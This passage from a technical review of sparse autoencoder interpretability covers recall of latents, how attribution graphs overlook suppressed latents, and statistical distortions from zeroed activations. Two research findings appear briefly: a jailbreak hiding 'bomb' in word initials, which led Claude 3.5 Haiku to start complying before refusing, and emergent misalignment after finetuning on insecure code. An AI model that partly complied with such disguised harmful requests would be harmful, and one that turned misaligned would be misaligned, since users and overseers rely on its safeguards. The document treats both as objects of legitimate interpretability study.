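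Low recall could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable passages. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed people several passages that activated an interpretable latent, along with one new passage, without telling them where the new one came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, and only one to be unrelated. For 24 passages that did activate the latent, 83% were judged indistinguishable, a difference equivalent to one passage in this smaller group.

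This supports the overall result but not every individual case. Eight interpretable latents had a recall of zero. For three of them, the generated passages began with the text that should have activated the latent, so the lack of earlier context may have kept it inactive.

Average recall was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fired. Recall also fell with dictionary width in all seven kinds of SAE from SAEBench. These included Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, so reducing absorption evidently doesn't prevent every kind of miss.

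Huang and colleagues found that width had almost no effect, but their largest dictionary had only 12,288 latents. The two papers' results on sparsity also differ. At a given width, Tian and colleagues found higher recall in SAEs with more active latents. Their Gemma Scope results come from JumpReLU SAEs, which don't limit how many latents can be active at once. They also tested reworded examples of each latent's typical inputs instead of paraphrases of particular texts.

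### What the filtering leaves out

Tian and colleagues dropped latents for which they couldn't find 15 activating passages in two million tokens. They also dropped those that failed to fire on more than 10% of their own examples after the passages were shortened. Without the second filter, a latent that needs a long context would appear to have poor recall because the test passages were short.

But a latent that fails on shortened versions of its own examples is likely to fail on similar new ones, so the filter partly selects for the quality the test measures. For the SAEBench SAEs, Tian and colleagues report an average recall of 0.830 before this filter and 0.983 after it. The 6% figure therefore describes interpretable latents that are fairly common and work on short passages. It can't be applied to the other 7,939 latents in the sample, whose recall on short texts is probably lower.

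The filters also removed a larger share of latents from wider dictionaries, 51% from SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% from those with a million. If the discarded latents have lower recall, then recall actually falls more steeply with width than reported. Tian and colleagues tried different cutoffs for the second filter and found the same trend each time.

The method may also miss absorption. The 15 examples for latent 6510 would contain many words that start with S, but not "short", because the latent doesn't fire on it. A language model asked for similar passages would probably write other S words, so the latent could get a high score without being tested on the words it always misses. The method therefore estimates recall on texts like those that already activate the latent, which may cover only part of the concept a researcher has in mind.

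### Recall when the concepts are known

Synthetic data lets researchers check every miss. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activation vectors from 16,384 known concepts, each with its own direction in 768 dimensions. Some concepts tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies like "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal". The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector for the concept its decoder direction matched best.

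Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88. By the formula above, their average recall was at least 0.79, the value it would have if precision were perfect. Dense probes reached an F1 of 0.974 and a recall of 0.968. The probes had the advantages of learning from labelled examples, using a cutoff tuned for each concept and covering only the 4,096 most frequent concepts. Still, their results show that most of the information the latents missed was available in the activation vectors.

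As with first letters, allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each concept vary more, F1 fell for every kind of SAE, because weak signals became hard to distinguish from interference.

Every synthetic concept is a single direction by design, so the SAE's misses in these results can't be explained by the concept being stored in some other form. Real models may well contain concepts that aren't single directions, along with other complications that the synthetic data leaves out, so the same SAE designs could have higher or lower recall in real models.

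### Labels that are too broad

Suppose a latent labelled "dogs" fires on puppies but not on adult dogs. It may be a puppy detector with the wrong label. Rewriting the description fixes this label error, and the zeros on adult dogs are then correct. A detection error remains even when the description is accurate, because the latent stays inactive on some examples of the concept it tracks.

Tian and colleagues left descriptions out of their method to keep these errors separate. In early experiments, they gave the language model an automatically generated description along with the examples, and the resulting passages were less likely to activate the latent. They believe some descriptions were too general.

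*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the concept and the latent as sets of inputs. The concept's set contains everything people would count as an example, and the latent's set contains every input that activates it. Either set can include inputs that the other lacks. A concept may be spread over several latents, and one latent may cover parts of several concepts.

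They also prove that some mismatches are unavoidable. A ReLU latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from everything else. In the earlier pressure example, a latent labelled "abnormal pressure" would have to fire at both ends of the line but not in the middle. However well it was trained, a latent that fires at the high end but not in the middle must be zero at the low end, so "high pressure" would be a more accurate label for it.

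It is more useful to treat latent 6510's zero on "short" as a detection error than to relabel the latent "starts with S, except for 'short'" and call the zero correct. "Short" starts with S like any other S word, and the experiments showed that the model uses the S direction on it. Calling a zero a detection error requires evidence beyond the latent's own activations, such as a dense probe that finds the concept or an intervention that changes the model's answer.

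### Concepts without a latent

At least 12,288 of SynthSAEBench's 16,384 concepts can't have a latent of their own, because the SAEs have only 4,096 latents. The F1 score of 0.88 doesn't count those concepts as misses, because it averages over latents and compares each one with its best-matching concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the dictionary too small because they think language models always contain more concepts than an SAE has latents. In a real model, Claude, some London boroughs had no latent even in the largest dictionary.

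An SAE may still reconstruct part of a concept that has no latent of its own. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE with a small dictionary can reduce its error by merging them into one latent, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. *HiPACE* (2026) studies a related case in which apples, bananas and pears share one direction for fruit instead of each having its own latent. It also calls this absorption, although here the general latent fires and the specific ones are missing, the reverse of what happened with "short".

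A search for the best latent will return something even if the dictionary has none for the concept. A researcher looking for pears might choose the latent that fires most often on a sample of texts about them. If many of those texts are recipes, the chosen latent could represent cooking and stay inactive on a description of a pear tree in an orchard. Lowering its threshold or improving its recall for cooking wouldn't make it detect pears. A dense probe trained on labelled texts could test whether the model represents pears at all.

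## Why do attribution methods overlook inactive latents?

Sometimes a latent is inactive because another latent has suppressed it, and the suppression helps explain the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has latents that promote an apology for not knowing the answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, other latents suppress these, and the model answers "Basketball". A standard explanation of that answer leaves out the apology latents because they are inactive.

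Such explanations come from attribution methods, which give each unit inside a model a share of the responsibility for an output, such as the score of a possible next token. One common method multiplies a latent's activation by its gradient:

shareᵢ = aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ

Here F is the output, and the gradient is how much F changes per unit increase in the activation aᵢ. A latent with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 gets a share of 1.5, which estimates how far F would fall if the latent were switched off. An inactive latent gets a share of zero, however large its gradient. This correctly reflects that switching it off changes nothing, but F might have been very different if the latent had fired.

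### When one latent silences another

Suppose latent B raises a model's refusal score by 1 for each unit of its activation. On one prompt, B's pre-activation would be 1.5 without latent A, but A lowers it by 2, to −0.5. B is a ReLU latent, so it outputs zero. If a researcher ablates A by setting it to zero, B activates at 1.5 and the refusal score rises by 1.5.

Activation times gradient assigns zero attribution to both latents. B's attribution is zero because its activation is zero. A is active, say at 2, but its gradient is zero. That gradient is the product of three slopes: −1 from A to B's pre-activation, the slope of B's ReLU, and 1 from B to the refusal score. B's pre-activation is below the ReLU's threshold, where the slope is 0, so the product is also 0.

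The gradient is accurate for small changes. Lowering A from 2 to 1.9 raises B's pre-activation only to −0.4, so B stays at zero. A has to fall below 1.5 before the refusal score changes.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) describes a requirement called sensitivity that rules out such results. If an input differs from a baseline in only one feature and the prediction also differs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Switching A off changes the refusal score, so A's attribution should be nonzero.

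### How attribution graphs choose their nodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another on a single prompt. The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with transcoder latents and adds back the reconstruction errors. It also keeps attention, which moves information between tokens, fixed. Each graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the reconstruction errors and the scores of possible next tokens.

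The edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times the weight between them, and a latent's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. B's incoming edges would be +1.5 from the rest of the prompt and −2 from A, which sum to −0.5, so B would be inactive. Its outgoing edge would then be 0 × 1 = 0. A researcher tracing back from the output would therefore never reach B or find A's effect on it.

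Leaving out inactive latents keeps the graphs manageable. The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku have up to 30 million latents, of which roughly a hundred are active on each token. Even after they prune the least influential nodes, a graph often has hundreds left.

Later work also excludes inactive latents. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates effects only for nonzero latents, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) include only active ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) further limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential latents.

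Graphs can show suppression when it is only partial. If A had lowered B from 1.5 to 0.5, the graph would include B as a node with a negative edge from A. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, used negative edges to find a latent that may suppress cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. It also found latents that influence a concept without firing on the concept's tokens. The graph included these latents because they were active elsewhere in the prompt, but a search restricted to the concept's tokens would have missed them.

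### The suppressed apology

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they built their graphs on the assumption that only active latents matter, and they give the apology latents as a counterexample. Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found these latents by comparing the question about Michael Jordan with the same question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. On the Batkin question, the apology latents fired and the model declined to answer. Latents that fire on any user-assistant conversation helped activate them, which suggests that the model declines by default. On the Jordan question, the apology latents were inactive or weaker.

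The researchers then traced back from the apology latents instead of from the word "Basketball". They found negative edges from latents for known names and known answers. When they activated those latents on the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the known-answer latents on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave words suggesting uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

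Activating the latents for unknown names didn't make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work needed strengths well above the latents' natural activations. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found SAE directions for known and unknown entities and used them to make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Its initial tests suggested that these directions disrupt the attention that normally carries facts about an entity to the final token. An attribution graph would miss this effect even if every latent involved were active, because attribution graphs don't explain how attention patterns form.

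In another case from the Haiku study, there was no obvious latent to trace back from. A user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and the model began to comply with the request before refusing. The graph couldn't show why it hadn't refused sooner. The researchers searched by hand for latents related to refusal or harmful requests and found two plausible ones. Both fired on the decoded word, but at only about 30% and 10% of their strength on a direct request. The researchers suspected that the model hadn't yet connected the word with the request to make one. In support of this explanation, strongly activating a latent for making a bomb at that point could produce an immediate refusal.

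### Integrated gradients and the jump at θ

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients partly to deal with flat gradients. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

shareᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the path

The shares add up to the difference in F between the two ends, a property called completeness.

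Suppose the path raises A from 0 to 2 and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The gradient is −1 for the first three quarters of the path, while B is active, and 0 after that. The average gradient is −0.75, so A's share is 2 × −0.75 = −1.5, which is its true effect. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Baseline | B's activation function | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| A off, rest of the prompt unchanged | ReLU | −1.5 |
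| Everything off | ReLU | 0 |
| A off, rest of the prompt unchanged | JumpReLU, θ = 1 | −0.5 |

In the second case, A and the input that excites B grow together from zero. A's effect is larger along the whole path, so B never fires and every gradient is zero. Completeness doesn't reveal the problem because the refusal score is the same at both ends of the path. Yet zero baselines are common. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for image models and a zero embedding for text.

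In the third case, the baseline is suitable but the JumpReLU causes an error. As A rises from 0 to 0.5, B falls gradually from 1.5 to 1, and the gradient reflects this loss of 0.5. B then drops straight from 1 to 0. The gradient is zero just below the threshold and −1 just above it, so the average gradient doesn't include the drop. A's share is too small by exactly θ, and averaging over more points doesn't reduce the error.

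*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists differentiability along the path among the assumptions behind integrated gradients. A ReLU has a kink at its threshold, so it isn't differentiable there, but it is still continuous. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the attributions for a ReLU network match those for smooth approximations of it.

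Replacing the jump with a steep ramp would restore completeness in theory, but researchers calculate the average from a limited number of points. If the ramp were 0.01 wide and the path had 20 points, each point would represent a change of 0.1 in A. The points would usually miss the ramp, but if one landed on it, the slope there would be about 100 and the point would contribute about 10 instead of 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted in the gated SAE paper that the discontinuity causes problems for this kind of approximation.

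These problems arise only if the gradient passes through an SAE's activation function. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) instead studies edits to the model's activation vectors along a latent's decoder direction. The threshold affects the size of some edits, but the gradient passes only through the model, which has no such jumps.

### Changing the reference value

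Guo and colleagues define a latent's attribution as the estimated effect of a particular edit, so the result depends on the edit. If z is the latent's activation and g is the gradient along its decoder direction, the estimates at one token are:

- −z × g for setting the latent to zero
- (r − z) × g for setting it to a reference value r, such as its average activation
- ε × g for adding a fixed amount ε of its direction

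The first is zero for any inactive latent, but the other two need not be. If B's average activation is 0.4 and its gradient is 1, setting B to its average would raise the refusal score by an estimated 0.4. This estimate needs only one backward pass per prompt, which gives the gradients for all the latents. However, the average is a poor reference for rare latents. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 with a strength of 5 has an average of 0.0005, so its estimated effect would be tiny.

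In 91–97% of cases across four combinations of model and SAE, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the answer's score. In one example, ablating a latent in Gemma 2 9B raised the probability of "Turkish" as the language people commonly speak in Turkey from 34.9% to 40.3%. These tests included only ablations that had some effect, so they don't show how accurate gradient estimates are for latents that were inactive throughout the prompt.

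Even an accurate estimate for B would show only what B would do if it fired, not that A kept it from firing.

### Ablations and matched prompts

Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive latents that are "one ablation away" from firing. If latent A suppresses latent B, ablating A would turn B on, and the researcher would learn what had suppressed it. But on a 20-token prompt with 100 active latents per token, testing every active latent takes 2,000 runs. Some of the latents that turn on may also have been just below their thresholds and have little effect on the answer.

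Single ablations also miss B if two latents suppress it. If A and another latent each lower B's pre-activation by 2, leaving it at −2.5, removing either one raises it only to −0.5, so B stays inactive. Testing every pair would take about two million runs.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) found a similar problem with active latents. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was tied to, partly because the model could get the same information from other tokens. The paper instead steers the model by adding or subtracting each latent's direction. Steering also works with inactive latents, but it doesn't show whether they would have fired without the suppression.

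Comparing matched prompts takes less computation. In the Haiku study, the researchers looked at latents active on at least one prompt of each pair, such as the Jordan and Batkin questions. This method finds B even if several latents suppress it, provided none of them fires on the other prompt. It still misses latents that are inactive on both prompts. Some differences may also come from the wording, as when Bolik and colleagues turned off latents by adding adjectives.

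The researcher also has to decide what to compare. Attribution graphs can reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that adding inactive latents based on a hypothesis gives up part of this advantage.

A matched prompt can also replace the zero baseline in integrated gradients. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a path between two matched prompts to study how a model chooses between options. The method combines two approximations, so the paper uses the scores only to discard unimportant components, not to rank the rest precisely.

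### Looking for inhibition in the weights

The weight from latent A to latent B is the same on every prompt, so researchers could look for strongly negative weights without running the model. But 30 million latents form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and many of the weights reflect interference rather than real connections. Keeping only pairs that often fire together would narrow the search, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it would also remove important inhibitory weights, because A and B never fire together if A always suppresses B.

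Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, ranked the later latents that each latent affects, using weights adjusted for how often latents fire together. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank similar latents, in groups of three to five, by how likely each was to change a model's answer. Adding the connected latents to the usual examples improved the score from 0.457 to 0.381, where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. The connections therefore help somewhat in predicting a latent's effects, but the adjustment would still hide a latent that another one always silences.

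### When the inhibitor is inactive

On the Batkin question, the known-answer latents were inactive, which allowed the apology latents to fire. An attribution graph of the apology would show the latents that promoted it but not the ones whose inactivity made it possible.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *What is Missing?* (2026). They trained a small network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. One output fired when the image had no green pixel, because green had a negative connection to that output. Integrated gradients highlighted only the pixels of other colours, since the image had no green pixel to which it could attribute green's effect.

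They make two changes to standard methods. The first calculates an output's attribution on images from other classes, where the inhibiting concept may be present and receive negative attribution. With this change, the green pixel appeared as an inhibitor in the small network. The second searches for image patches that minimize a neuron's pre-activation.

Hesse and colleagues tested the second method on larger classifiers. They took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel or neuron in the final layer and pasted a patch into a corner of each image. The table gives the average activations.

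| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Inhibition also mattered when the researchers tried to remove a bias. They trained classifiers on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a coloured patch. The usual correction discourages a classifier from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. But when they added patches to malignant lesions instead, the corrected classifier recognised only 17% of them, because it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. They raised this to 43% by also penalising the patch's negative attribution for the malignant class.

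The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation in that experiment, and the amount grows with the number of classes. The method also needs images that contain the inhibiting concept, and noise can produce negative shares without real inhibition. Hesse and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers, but suggest it could identify which concepts suppress a language model's next-token predictions.

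## How do zeros distort averages, correlations and comparisons?

Researchers often average a latent's activation over thousands of tokens, then compare that average between two sets of texts or correlate the latent with other latents. These calculations treat every zero as an exact measurement of 0, although the pre-activation behind it could have been −0.1 or −10.

### Averages after ReLU

Suppose a latent's pre-activations on a group of texts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation 1. After ReLU, the mean activation is

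μΦ(μ) + φ(μ)

Here Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ, and φ(μ) is the height of the standard normal curve at μ. Φ(μ) is also the latent's firing rate, the share of tokens on which the latent is active.

| Mean pre-activation | Firing rate | Mean over all tokens | Mean over active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.01 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 0.53 |
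| −2 | 2.3% | 0.008 | 0.37 |

The first two groups differ by 1 before ReLU and by 0.93 after it. The last two also differ by 1 before ReLU, but by only 0.07 after it. The slope of the formula is Φ(μ), which is the firing rate, so a small shift in the pre-activations changes the average by the shift times the firing rate. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, the average changes by only a thousandth of the shift.

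Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the activations helps, because ReLU also reduces their spread. The standardised difference is 1.00 for the first pair of groups and 0.39 for the second. Ratios instead make the second difference look larger than the first, because the mean activation halves between the first two groups and falls by a factor of almost ten between the last two.

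A JumpReLU latent can exaggerate differences between groups as well as hide them. With a threshold of 5, groups with mean pre-activations of 5.5 and 4.5 have mean activations of 4.2 and 1.7, because a token's activation changes by at least 5 when its pre-activation crosses the threshold. Groups with mean pre-activations of 3 and 2 differ by only 0.12 in mean activation.

The normal distribution is a simplification because a large sample of text mixes tokens with and without a given concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found roughly normal activations only within a single concept. If finetuning strengthens a concept only on tokens where its latent already fires, the average captures the whole change. Some differences below the threshold reflect only interference, so losing them removes nothing of interest.

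### Floor effects in psychology

In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, the average latent was at zero on more than 99.999% of tokens. Psychologists worry about floor effects when far fewer scores are at the minimum. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version of Adult Food Preferences Questionnaire (FPQ-Adult)* uses a common cut-off, under which a scale has a floor or ceiling effect if at least 15% of people get the lowest or highest possible score.

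Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people taking a test twice, with a maximum score that hid differences among the best performers. Their results apply equally to floors if the true scores are symmetrically distributed. When the true scores improved by half a standard deviation and their spread stayed the same, an ordinary t-test on 100 people underestimated the improvement by 15% when 10% of the first scores were at the maximum, and by 39% when 30% were.

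The t-test could also produce false positives. When the true means were equal, 30% of first scores were at the maximum, and the second set of scores was 1.5 times as spread out, the difference was significant in 46% of simulations instead of the expected 5%. With 500 people instead of 100, the figure rose to 99%, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

The same thing can happen with latents. If two groups of texts both have a mean pre-activation of −1 but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, their mean activations are 0.08 and 0.23. The second group seems to contain nearly three times as much of the concept, but its pre-activations only vary more.

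Floors and ceilings can also make equal changes look unequal. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* describes how this affects comparisons of patients before and after surgery. Patients who start near the top of a well-being scale have less room to improve, so a group that starts out healthier may seem to benefit less. Similarly, suppose finetuning raises a latent's pre-activations by 1 on two topics, where their means were −2 and 1. The mean activation rises by 0.07 on the first topic and 0.93 on the second, so finetuning seems to have affected the latent about 12 times as much on the second.

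Switching to ranks doesn't recover the lost information, because all the zeros are tied. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated an exam that became too easy for its candidates. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to about 25%, the rank correlation used to assess the top fifth of candidates fell from 0.55 to 0.28. A scale designed for bounded abilities did no better, since candidates who answer every question correctly have identical data.

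A floor sometimes makes little difference to an estimate. *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores* analysed the scores of low-income Mexican-American preschool children. Accounting for the floor hardly changed the estimated effects, but it reduced their standard errors, which made some results statistically significant.

Many extreme scores don't prove that a real difference is hidden, either. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, describe a dispute over a 2008 experiment in which people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no such effect, and one proposed explanation was that many participants had given the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data using ranks, without the extreme values, and with a model for censored scores, and still found no significant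 effect. Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations confirmed that floors and ceilings can hide real effects, so researchers have to check each case.

### Ranking latents by how much they change

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. To find latents involved in this misbehaviour, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranked them by how much their average activation changed during finetuning. A latent for a toxic persona still ranked 58th when the ranking used only the finetuning data, without any prompts chosen to reveal misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) keeps the 200 latents with the largest increases in each domain and the 200 with the largest decreases, then selects from them by hand.

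Ranking latents by how much finetuning changes their average activation can find important latents, but it favours those that fire often or strongly. A latent with an average of 0.01 can fall by at most 0.01, however strongly finetuning suppresses its concept, but it can rise without any such limit. The largest decreases will therefore mostly come from latents that were very active before finetuning.

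The result also depends on whether you average before or after encoding. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 3 on one token and −1 on nine others. Encoding each token and then averaging gives a mean activation of 0.3. Averaging the activation vectors first and then encoding the result gives a pre-activation of −0.6, so the latent's activation is zero.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares datasets by how many of their documents activate each latent. This prevents a few very strong activations from dominating the comparison, but it makes the result depend on document length. A latent that fires at random on 0.1% of tokens will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token documents and 63% of 1,000-token documents.

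### Correlations between latents

Rectification also weakens correlations, especially negative ones. Take two latents whose pre-activations are jointly normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. After ReLU, the average product of their activations is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / 2π

*Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) uses this formula, which is a standard result in the theory of neural networks. Subtracting the product of the two means, 1/2π, and dividing by the variance of each activation, (π − 1)/2π, gives the new correlation:

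r = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1) / (π − 1)

A latent with a mean pre-activation of 0 fires half the time, which is unusual for an SAE. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) gives a version of the product formula for nonzero means. The last column of the table applies it to latents with a mean of −2, which fire on 2.3% of tokens.

| Correlation before ReLU | After ReLU, mean 0 | After ReLU, mean −2 |
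|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.43 | +0.17 |
| −0.5 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| −1 | −0.47 | −0.01 |

If two latents are perfect opposites, one is most negative when the other is most positive, but ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. If the latents are also rare, both are zero most of the time, and their correlation is almost the same as that of unrelated latents.

Clustering latents by correlation can group latents that fire together, but it can't reliably separate opposite latents from unrelated ones. Comparisons between texts have the same problem. If two latents have pre-activations of 3 and −2 on one text and −2 and 3 on another, the cosine similarity of the two texts is −0.92. After ReLU, the activations are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the similarity is 0, the lowest possible value for two non-negative vectors.

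Counting shared zeros as agreement makes almost any two texts look alike. Suppose an SAE has a million latents, and two tokens each activate 100 of them, with none in common. The tokens still match on 99.98% of the latents, because nearly all are inactive on both. Dividing the number of latents active on both tokens by the number active on at least one gives 0, which describes the overlap better.

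### Counting latents that fire together

Researchers can also ignore activation strength and count how often two latents fire on the same token. For the latents with mean 0, *An Application of the Holonomic Gradient Method to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) gives the probability that both fire as (π − arccos ρ)/2π, where ρ is their correlation. This is 1/3 for a correlation of +0.5, 1/4 for 0 and 1/6 for −0.5.

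Such differences are hard to detect for rare latents. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 1,000 should fire together about once in a million tokens. They have a 37% chance of never firing together in a sample of that size, so a count of zero is weak evidence that they are opposites.

The measure of association also affects which pairs stand out. In this example, two pairs of latents have been run on a million tokens:

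| | Rare pair | Common pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which each latent fires | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected joint firings if independent | 1 | 10,000 |
| Observed joint firings | 10 | 20,000 |
| Observed divided by expected | 10 | 2 |
| Correlation of the on-off values | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The ratio ranks the rare pair first, while the correlation ranks the common pair first. *Characterization and reduction of variability in selection based on effect-size* (2016) reports the same opposing biases in data on which diseases occur together. When used to select the top 1% of disease pairs, relative risk favoured pairs with few expected joint cases, and correlation favoured pairs with many.

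### Firing rate, overall mean or active mean?

Suppose a researcher runs the bridge latent on 1,000 tokens from each of three sources:

| Source | Active tokens | Strength when active | Firing rate | Mean over all tokens | Mean over active tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 100 | 2 | 10% | 0.20 | 2 |
| Travel guides | 30 | 10 | 3% | 0.30 | 10 |
| Engineering manuals | 10 | 15 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |

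A different source ranks first on each measure. The firing rate suits questions about how often the latent detects something, and the overall mean suits questions about its average contribution to the reconstruction. The mean over active tokens measures how strongly the latent responds when it fires.

The active mean is risky for comparisons because the set of active tokens can change. If a latent's pre-activations on two tokens are 3 and −0.5, its active mean is 3. Raising both by 1 gives 4 and 0.5, which lowers the active mean to 2.25 because the second token's weak activation now counts towards it. Reporting the firing rate alongside the active mean would show that more tokens had become active.

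Medians don't solve the problem for sparse latents, because the median activation of any latent that fires on less than half of tokens is zero. They did help in a simulated test with a maximum score, where *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* found that the ceiling distorted the median less than the mean, and the variance most of all.

### What the strongest examples leave out

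A latent's strongest examples are truncated data, so an automatic description based on them alone may be too narrow. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They had a language model describe each latent from 40 examples, which were either the strongest ones, a random sample of active ones, or an equal number from different parts of the activation range. A second model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent.

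Descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts than descriptions based on samples from the whole activation range, but they missed more of the active texts, especially where the latent fired weakly. Their median score was 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the whole-range descriptions and 0.51 for random ones. Some of the whole-range descriptions were too vague to be useful.

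Testing a description on only the strongest examples would hide this weakness. Yet one of the tests studied in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares a latent's strongest examples with random inactive texts. The paper also found that on three of four common tests, the ten latents that scored best on one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as chance would predict. A short list of "most interpretable" latents may therefore depend mainly on which examples the researcher sampled.

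Some researchers now describe latents using a mix of strong and weak examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to ten of each latent's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. It also tested the descriptions on texts where the latent was inactive, including some where a similar latent fired.

### Does activation strength matter?

If a latent is essentially a switch, then researchers lose little by recording only whether it fires. Paulo and colleagues argue that, because latents are so rarely active, a two-valued prediction could capture most of a latent's variance: zero when it is inactive and its average nonzero activation otherwise. For a rare latent, the share captured is about

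a² / (a² + s²)

where a is the mean of its nonzero activations and s is their standard deviation. This is 80% if s is half of a, but only 50% if they are equal. A latent can therefore be very rare and still vary too much in strength for a switch to describe it well.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether strong and weak activations mean the same thing. They showed people four passages that activated a latent about equally strongly and one that didn't activate it. People picked the odd one out 65% of the time, and 78% when the four activations were among the strongest. Weak activations were harder to interpret, but people still did better than the 20% expected from guessing.

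In a second test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so with a different strength. A language model found a very weak activation among four very strong ones 51% of the time, which suggests that many latents don't simply turn on or off for one concept. But when the model had to find a strong activation among weak ones, it did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, so the latents didn't behave like clean measures of degree either.

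In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders whose latents could output only 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to interpret, but replacing part of the model with the binary version harmed its predictions more than using the ordinary version did. Some binary latents fired extremely often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. When the researchers weighted latents by how often they fired, the ordinary versions scored slightly better. They suggest that information previously carried by weak activations had moved into these frequent latents.

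Another approach is to remove the differences in activation strength and test whether the model still works. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaced each unit's activations with two values, one for low activations and one for high, and measured how much worse the model did its task. If performance stays about the same, explaining when the units switch between low and high may be enough. Otherwise, the explanation also has to account for how active they are.

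Fereidouni and colleagues found that how strongly a latent activates can show which concept it is responding to. For each part of speech, they listed the 80 latents with the highest mean activation in a Gemma Scope SAE, and about 18% of latents appeared on all four lists. Judged only by these lists, the shared latents don't distinguish between parts of speech, but some latents active for several concepts had clearly different ranges of activation for each.

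They used these ranges to make a model forget one category of news at a time. One method set the relevant latents to zero, while another reduced each activation according to how likely it was to have come from the target category. On an SAE with about 65,000 latents, both methods lowered accuracy on the target category by about 60 percentage points more than on the others. But setting the latents to zero raised the model's perplexity by 4.8, compared with 0.2 for the second method.

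## What can statistics for censored data recover?

The easiest way to recover the values that an SAE's activation function set to zero is to save the pre-activations along with the activations, so nothing has to be estimated.

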